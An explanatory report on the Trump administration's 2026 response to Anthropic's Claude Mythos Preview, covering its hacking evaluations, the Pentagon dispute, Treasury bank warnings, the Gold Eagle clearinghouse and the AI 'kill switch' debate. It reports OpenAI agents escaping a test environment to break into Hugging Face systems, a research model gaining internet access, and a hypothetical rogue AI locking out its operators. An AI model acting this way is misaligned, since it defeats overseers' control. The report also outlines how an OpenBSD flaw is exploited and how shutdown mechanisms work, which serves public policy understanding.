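# The Trump administration's response to Claude Mythos Preview

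## Claude Mythos Preview and federal AI policy in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is an artificial intelligence model from Anthropic, a San Francisco company best known for its chatbot Claude. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but declined to put it on general sale because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. About fifty organisations received it first so that they could repair their own systems. President Donald Trump's administration had until then promised to keep the federal government from interfering with AI companies. In the eight weeks after the announcement, its officials warned bankers about the model and sought a say in who could use it, and Trump spoke in favour of a "kill switch" for AI. On June 2, after one postponement, he signed an executive order on government access to the most capable models before their release.

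### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that writes text and code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical account that Anthropic published with the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. If they are right, any company that builds a model sufficiently good at programming will end up with one that is also good at hacking.

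Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that to break into a system, an attacker has to find a vulnerability (a mistake in the software) and then write an exploit (working code that takes advantage of the mistake). Earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues tested models' ability to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox web browser that Mozilla had fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning.

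Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That total is partly an extrapolation. Outside experts had checked 198 of the reports by hand, a small share of the total, and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

The British government's AI Security Institute provided an outside evaluation of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, a class of task that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it in a simulated company network where a full takeover takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had ever done. Because the network had no defenders watching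 it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside. Later models have surpassed these results. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI could not rule out that its own later model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

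### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which the company gave a closed group access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase (the only bank), the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic had briefed senior federal officials beforehand, and it later gave some government agencies access.

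Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and test them on a less risky Claude model, before widely selling models of Mythos Preview's class. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers had been most worried by the model's ability to turn single flaws into building blocks and join them into a complete attack. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme for security professionals, which had three levels of access.

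### Why one tool serves attackers and defenders

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists when someone finds it. The oldest that Carlini and colleagues described had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many organisations use it for firewalls.

When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start, so an attacker could send a start position about two billion bytes out of range. The arithmetic then overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the position as both below the gap and above everything already received. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. Anyone able to connect to the machine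 could do this repeatedly.

A report of that flaw is as useful to a criminal as to a maintainer. OpenBSD's maintainers used it to write a patch, but an attacker who found the flaw first could have knocked out corporate networks before a patch existed. The search was also cheap. A thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

Much therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers find flaws first, and by how long. On the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and the model could also write exploits for publicly known flaws that many owners had not yet fixed. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compared the model to fuzzers, programs that throw random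 input at software until it crashes, which frightened security specialists at first and are now a standard tool of defence. But a fuzzer only finds the crash and leaves an expert to work out the attack, whereas Mythos Preview could often do both. They also conceded that attackers might have the advantage for a time if AI companies released such models carelessly.

### Federal policy before the announcement

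No federal law required Anthropic to be careful, to tell the government about a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time), or to wait for approval before selling it.

President Joe Biden had come closest to creating such a duty. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told agencies to find and undo what they had done under Biden's. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a programme for cutting regulation, building data centres faster and selling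 American AI abroad. The plan also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, including hacking, but proposed no power to demand a model for testing.

Some states had meanwhile begun to pass AI laws. California passed one in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that the Commerce Department judged onerous. The state laws remained law because a president cannot cancel them by executive order.

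At the federal level, only voluntary testing remained. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, examined models under agreements that developers could decline to sign, and it could not block a release. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back was therefore voluntary, and a competitor with a similar model was free to release it.

Several parts of the government had reason to be involved. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, oversaw CAISI and export controls on technology. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, coordinated federal cybersecurity policy from the White House. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, is part of the Defense Department and has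 the deepest expertise in breaking into computers. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, was responsible for the stability of the banks.

Susie Wiles ran the White House staff and could settle disputes between departments. Kevin Hassett directed the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had shaped the administration's hands-off approach as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

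### The dispute with the Pentagon

In April 2026 the government was also fighting Anthropic in court. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision.

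Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that the government could not do without it. Amodei refused. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense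 six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Bessent took Claude out of the Treasury the following week. Little more than a month later, he was warning banks about Anthropic's newest model.

"Supply chain risk" is a legal term for the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive government system. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under both Section 3252, which covers the military's own national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate case on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. Late that month Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the bans before her. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to do the same in its case on April 8, the day after the Mythos announcement. According to the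 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges did not want to manage the department's purchases of AI during an active military conflict. As a result, the government technology outlet MeriTalk reported, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not for the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

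The courts' full rulings split the same way. On August 27 Lin held that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Michael had also written to Amodei on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also counted Mythos against the government, because officials were discussing sensitive joint work with a company they had called a potential saboteur.

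On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered within the contract. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot change an installed model does not fully address this concern, which is about how the company builds its next one. Another part of her order partly addresses it. The military and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before approving it for use, and nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss such a defect.

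Both rulings still stood as of the last reports, in November 2026. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from Defense Department work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Lin's decision blocks both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration in September as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

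An appeal against Lin's ruling was likely, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 for a rehearing. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

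## Bessent's warnings to the banks and the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. In June, Trump put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws meant to serve all of the country's critical infrastructure, not only banks.

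### The April 7 meeting

Bloomberg first reported the private meeting two days after it took place. Azhar, Méndez and Thomas confirmed it for Reuters the same day through two unnamed sources, in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists five of the chief executives: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. He was the only head of a major bank to miss it, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, which summarizes CNBC's reporting.

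The others were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest American lenders, and received the invitation there at short notice. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent brought the bankers over while they were in town and, with Powell, "went through the cyber risks".

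No one said more than that on the record. People who spoke anonymously described the guest list and Dimon's absence, and told Bloomberg that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The Treasury did not respond to questions from Bloomberg or Reuters, and the Fed declined to comment.

Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence made it clear that the concern was about the financial system as a whole. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court, so a warning about the company's product from Bessent alone might have looked like part of that fight. The Fed is independent of the White House, and its examiners know the banks' operations closely.

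Hassett also claimed on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", but Anthropic described the decision as its own. It made wider sales conditional on better safeguards and did not mention official approval. Its briefings to senior officials before the announcement may well have given the government some influence, but no law required the company to wait for their approval.

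According to the first reports, the banks were told to be aware of the danger and defend their systems. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported in those accounts that Bessent or Powell urged the banks to test Mythos Preview themselves. JPMorgan, whose chief executive was absent, was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners and therefore the best placed to run such tests.

A week later, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent out a memorandum for companies in every industry, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). It recommends installing patches faster, which requires a complete list of a company's devices and programs and enough trained staff to test each patch first. It also recommends checking the security of smaller software suppliers, dividing networks so that a break-in at one point cannot spread, and improving the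 systems that detect intruders. The firm acknowledged that none of these measures was new.

### Why the banks came first

Regulators class all the banks at the meeting as systemically important, meaning that trouble at one could threaten the whole financial system. The danger to banks lay mostly in software that they share with everyone else. None of the flaws that Anthropic had described was specific to banking. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as that of the victim's bank.

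Banks run on commercial operating systems and open-source components, which are free code that anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Many commercial products contain such components without any record of them. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* gives the example of Log4j, a logging tool that hackers exploited in 2021. The government and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software. A similar flaw could expose many banks to attack at once.

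Banks also tend to keep software in service for a long time, because replacing the program that records customers' balances is expensive and risky. Flaws in old software can go unnoticed for decades, as the 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD showed. Old programs are also awkward to patch if few engineers still understand them and the bank cannot stop processing payments during the repair.

Banks also send each other payments all day, and each counts on incoming money to cover what it sends out. If an attack stops one bank from paying, the others may have to borrow or delay their own payments. Depositors can spread the damage further, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay all of them at once. A bank that was never hacked could face a run if its customers learned that it used the same software as one that was.

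Regulators already made banks hold some capital against cyberattacks and other "operational" risks, such as lawsuits and dishonest employees. Banks sometimes objected that nobody could measure these risks well. Capital can absorb the losses from an attack but cannot restore a corrupted record of who owns what.

Authorities in other countries reacted similarly. The Bank of Canada and Canada's finance ministry met bank executives on April 10, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting with banks and insurers.

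### Whether the alarm was excessive

The threat may have been less new than an urgent summons to the Treasury implied. In the British government's tests, Mythos Preview took over a small, undefended network, whereas a large bank has people watching its network. The lawyers' remedies were also standard. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop in July that AI-assisted attacks might turn out to be familiar ones carried out with new tools, in which case "phishing is still phishing". He thought it equally possible that something about them was fundamentally different, and said policymakers were still finding out which was true.

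The best reply is that attackers can exploit flaws faster than banks can patch them. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's finding that patches came out on average seven days after attackers had working exploits. It adds that hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. A bank that takes a month to test and install a patch is following the standard advice but is still exposed for that month. Mandiant published its figure in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the model cannot have caused the lag. But the lag would be more dangerous if attackers had a more capable model, and that was a fair reason to warn the banks before such models became common.

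### Bessent and the bank supervisors after April

Accounts of Bessent's warning in April come from Hassett and from anonymous sources. Bessent's own words are on record from July 14, when the administration launched the clearinghouse. In a statement published that day by the White House (2026), he said the Treasury would "continue to harness frontier AI capabilities to stay ahead of our adversaries". He did not name Mythos. His emphasis had moved from the danger of such models to their usefulness, but this is poor evidence that he had changed his mind. He was promoting a programme that relies on AI to find flaws, and he could consistently believe that the models were useful for this purpose and dangerous in the wrong hands.

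Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, told senators at his confirmation hearing that the Fed needed to be proactive about cyber risks from AI models. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, published a framework for supervising how banks use AI. On December 1 the heads of the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the credit union regulator appeared before a House committee with Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. Bowman said the Fed worked "very closely" with financial firms to understand how they were using AI models to find and patch flaws (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

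Most of the discussion Bracken describes was about the regulators' own computers. A week earlier, an intruder had breached part of the systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that tracks money laundering, and the bureau had taken some systems offline. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said his agency had hired a new information security chief and was checking its public websites for weaknesses. Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators were taking the threat seriously and blamed the breach partly on the removal of safeguards.

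According to Bracken, none of the four regulators announced a new deadline for banks to patch their systems. New York's financial regulator came closer, advising the firms it supervises to review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster, as the law firm Wiley Rein reports in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

### The clearinghouse

Trump ordered the creation of the clearinghouse in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and organise the writing and distribution of patches. Participation is voluntary for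 companies. The rest of the order deals mainly with the government's own defences and its access to new models before release.

The administration announced the clearinghouse on July 14, twelve days after the deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the order implies that AI companies, or others using their models, would scan software for flaws. The software's makers would write patches, and operators of critical infrastructure would install them.

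Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute with government funding. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone could use it to submit a flaw. Gold Eagle's software then checks whether the flaw appears genuine and whether someone has already reported it. A report that passes and meets the rules for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in the security industry, the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a patch, and only then publishes the details.

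VINCE uses automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports before they reach the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has connected people who find flaws with software makers for decades. A senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government would prioritise the flaws and help fix them. The last step is to send the patch, or advice on managing without one, to the people who run the affected systems. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that at the launch the administrators were still building a way to share details of unpatched flaws without leaking them.

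The White House and CISA described Gold Eagle somewhat differently. In July the White House official told reporters that it would use Mythos and other commercial models to hunt for flaws. CISA's fact sheet of August 14 described a more modest piece of software that would receive reports, validate them and remove duplicates. CISA also said that Gold Eagle would supplement the private sector's work and that VINCE remained the agency's main tool for disclosure. On that description, Gold Eagle would largely screen reports for VINCE, which already existed.

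Experts disagreed about how much the filter would help. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Katie Moussouris, a co-author of the international standards for handling reported flaws, saw more value in it. In *Gold Eagle*, an article published by her company, Luta Security, she points out that people still do most of the work of checking and fixing flaws, and that the volunteers who maintain open-source software are getting more reports than they can handle.

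Ranking flaws is harder to do centrally than checking whether they are real, because a flaw's urgency varies between organisations. If a bank runs a flawed program on a server that faces the internet, and a hospital runs the same program on a machine with no outside connection, the bank should patch immediately but the hospital can wait. CISA has issued four criteria for federal agencies to use in ranking patches, and Moussouris argues that at least two of them depend on each organisation's circumstances. A central office can tell organisations which flaws attackers are using, which the government may know better than anyone, but no single ranking will be right for all of them.

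Mayer Brown found the disclosure rules just as unsettled. The White House had not said how long participants could keep a finding among themselves, or whether a software company could warn customers outside the programme. Attackers can learn where to look from a wide warning issued before the patch is ready, but if only participants are warned, outsiders keep running software that participants know is unsafe.

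### What it means to deconflict a scan

"Deconflict" is a military word for keeping friendly forces out of each other's way. To see how it applies to software, suppose that a free library for opening image files has a flaw that lets a doctored picture take over a computer. Thousands of products use the library, and one volunteer maintains it. In the same week, a bank, an AI company, a federal agency and an independent researcher abroad each use a model to search the library's code.

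Without coordination, all four pay for the search. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost a little under $20,000, so four of that size would cost nearly $80,000 and turn up many of the same flaws. The volunteer then receives four reports. One describes a crash, another points to a faulty line of code, a third includes a working exploit, and the fourth proposes a patch that breaks something else. The volunteer has to work out that they all concern the same mistake before starting to fix it. Each finder also has its own timetable for publishing, and the first to publish exposes everyone still waiting for the patch.

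Now suppose the bank, the AI company and the agency belong to the clearinghouse and tell it what they plan to scan. The bank takes the image library, and the other two move on to software nobody has examined. If two of them have already scanned the library, the clearinghouse matches their reports and sends the volunteer one confirmed account with the best evidence from each. When the patch is ready, it goes to all participants, including those that never scanned the library.

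The researcher abroad, who is not a member, scans the library anyway. Moussouris considers this the idea's main limit, because a clearinghouse can steer only its own participants. She expects them to save some computing time, and she told Cybersecurity Dive that a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Some duplication is also useful, because a model does not find the same things on every run, and a second search of important software may catch what the first one missed.

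### Why the Treasury leads it

CISA seems the obvious agency to run such a programme, and Trump did not explain in the order why he chose the Treasury. The likeliest reason, given by Cybersecurity Dive, is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Bessent had also been in touch with the bank chiefs about the model since the day it was announced. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the Treasury's public remarks suggested an early focus on financial institutions, although the White House said the programme would cover critical infrastructure in general.

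Section 2(c) of the order gives CISA separate work. The agency must issue binding instructions on defending civilian federal systems and help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools. Where appropriate, those tools include the AI models with the strongest hacking abilities. A large bank would therefore naturally contact the Treasury under the order, while a community bank may turn to CISA.

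Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, thought the arrangement was perverse. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had tasked CISA with warning people about flaws, and that the administration had then hollowed out the agency, ended an important channel for working with industry and frozen many of its partnerships. He wanted the administration to restaff CISA and rebuild those partnerships. Moussouris argued that this kind of work depends on trust. Researchers and software makers had built that trust with the CERT Coordination Center over decades, and they had working relationships with CISA, but they had no such relationships with the Treasury.

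In practice the Treasury relies heavily on both CISA and Carnegie Mellon. CISA helps to run Gold Eagle and wrote the public guidance on it, and reports go to Carnegie Mellon's analysts through the university's platform. This weakens the complaint that the Treasury lacks the expertise, but also makes it less clear what the Treasury adds. Moussouris mentions, however, that CISA itself left access keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

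### Members, money and legal protection

The White House did not name the participating companies. It mentioned open-source partners and operators of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic had said it would join. Several private programmes with overlapping aims had started within weeks of the launch. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft support, coordinates the handling of flaws in open-source software. Chainguard set up Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, which sells fixes. Lorenc hoped they could all work together, but a researcher who finds a flaw now has to decide whom to tell and in what order.

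An unnamed person told CNBC in July that the clearinghouse would give the White House control over which companies could use new AI models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's article. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve releases and that companies decided their timing and scope. Section 2(d) of the order includes no power over access to models. A different section describes a voluntary process for choosing early users.

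Gold Eagle started without its own funding. The White House said it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources". Moussouris doubted that this would be enough, because the CERT Coordination Center lacked the analysts for a programme of this size. She warned that without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. The backlog would also be dangerous, because a spy agency or criminal gang that broke into the database would find serious, unfixed flaws without having to search for them itself.

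Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate, because a firm that reports an unpatched flaw in its own product gives the government written proof that it knew about the problem. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said there was little detail on how the programme would protect such firms, and he wanted Congress to amend the law.

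The existing protection came from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law that shares its initials with the agency. It shields companies from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory penalties when they share information about cyber threats. In February 2026 Congress extended it only to September 30, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). The administration asked for ten more years, and the senior White House official said that without renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley Rein suggested that contracts with participants might replace some of the protection if the law lapsed, and advised companies to check whether the law covered their work with Gold Eagle at all.

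### Results

On the day of the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but it gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's value was still unclear. Moussouris had urged the government to record, before the programme got going, how quickly organisations were patching, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had helped.

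The number of patches would be a better test of the clearinghouse than the number of reports. Moussouris noted that, by Anthropic's public count, software makers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws reported to them. The clearinghouse can spare those makers duplicate and mistaken reports, but somebody still has to write each patch and somebody else has to install it. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to be using. He said coordination "does not create the engineers" needed to deploy the fixes.

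## Trump's "kill switch" remark and what shutting off an AI model would take

A week after Bessent and Powell warned the banks about Mythos Preview, Trump told Maria Bartiromo in a Fox Business interview that there should be a "kill switch" for AI. Bartiromo had introduced the phrase, and neither explained it. People use it for anything from a halt command on a developer's computers to a legal power to make a company stop.

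### The interview

Trump recorded the interview on April 14, 2026, and Fox Business broadcast it the next day. Much of it covered the war with Iran and the economy. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT: President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo* (2026), Bartiromo brought up the emergency meeting with the banks and asked whether Trump saw a systemic threat. "Not systemic, we'll work it out," he said. He said that AI had some bad aspects but mostly good ones, such as finding cures for diseases, and that "we have to be careful with it". Then he praised Bessent, called Powell a disaster and complained about the cost of the Federal Reserve's building work.

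Bartiromo later asked whether, in the worst case, AI could undermine confidence in the banking system. "Yeah, probably," Trump said, but he said it could also make banking "better and safer and more secure". She then asked whether government should have "some safeguards" and, in the same question, "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?" (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.) Trump replied, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." He said the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and that AI would be bigger than the internet. Bartiromo then moved on to the midterm elections.

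Trump agreed to someone else's suggestion of a kill switch in three words and then changed the subject, so "called for" overstates his position. He did not say who would control the switch, what it would turn off or whether he wanted a law. "Backs" is a fair verb, and Reuters used it in *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026), which mentions the kill switch in the text but not in the headline.

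Bartiromo's question also mixed two dangers. Bessent and Powell had warned about hackers who might use a model to break into banks, while a kill switch for agents suggests an AI system that acts against its owner's wishes. The developer may be able to stop a hacker by cutting off one customer's account, but it may have to shut off the model itself to stop a runaway agent.

### Stopping a model on its developer's computers

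Most American frontier models run on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. The developer can shut off such a model for everyone, block one customer, slow the model down or disable a single feature.

OpenAI has a working system of this kind. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent decides each step by generating new output, so it can do nothing more once the output stops.

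But shutting off the model doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it has copied data or installed an ordinary program on somebody else's machine, the copies remain and the program keeps running. A computer can also carry out many commands in 35 seconds, and that count starts only when someone gives the order, after noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI has also cut frontier training off from the live internet, which limits the damage a model can do before anyone reacts.

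Companies that use agents can stop them without the developer's help. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft unit that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work, such as passwords and digital keys. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. However, the model keeps running for everyone else, and a company can block only the credentials it controls.

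Developers can lose this control when a model runs on a customer's own machines. Anthropic, for example, could not switch off the military's copies of Claude.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the discussion is misplaced. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being turned off. He would rather have mandatory monitoring. In July, however, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident does not refute Gates, because breaking into a computer is different from staying there and resisting shutdown, but it does make his view less reassuring. He is right that monitoring matters, because nobody will use a halt system until they know they need it.

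### Cutting off the machines

If a developer cannot or will not stop a model, the owner of the data centre can disconnect the servers or turn off the power. A *Washington Examiner* opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people in charge. A software command might well fail in that case, but the servers would still need electricity.

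Turning off the power also stops other customers' programs on the same machines. The operator has to know every machine that is running the model, because any copy it misses keeps running, and a popular model may run in many data centers owned by several companies.

Controls built into the chips could reach more of those copies. The best-known advocate is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to the interview the day after the broadcast in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He called Trump "exactly right" but went well beyond Trump's remarks. He argued that Mythos had shown how exposed the economy was to AI hacking, and that more capable systems were coming. If companies built highly superhuman AI, which the institute thinks they should not, he saw no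 hope of keeping control through software safeguards alone and said people would need to be able to stop the hardware.

Aguirre said this was entirely feasible because AI chips already have the kind of security features that let people shut down an iPhone remotely, the institute had built a prototype, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could surely do the same at scale. He gave no test results. The comparison with a phone is also imperfect because the owner of a data centre, unlike a phone owner who wants the lock to work, may have good reason to defeat a lock that somebody else controls, and has the chips in hand and plenty of time to try.

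Researchers had proposed designs for such a lock in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested a chip that would run only with a valid "operating license". HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar plan in more detail. Each AI chip would have an extra processor holding a cryptographic certificate, a piece of data that a regulator signs and that outsiders cannot forge. The regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate expired. The chip might also disable itself if someone tampered with it.

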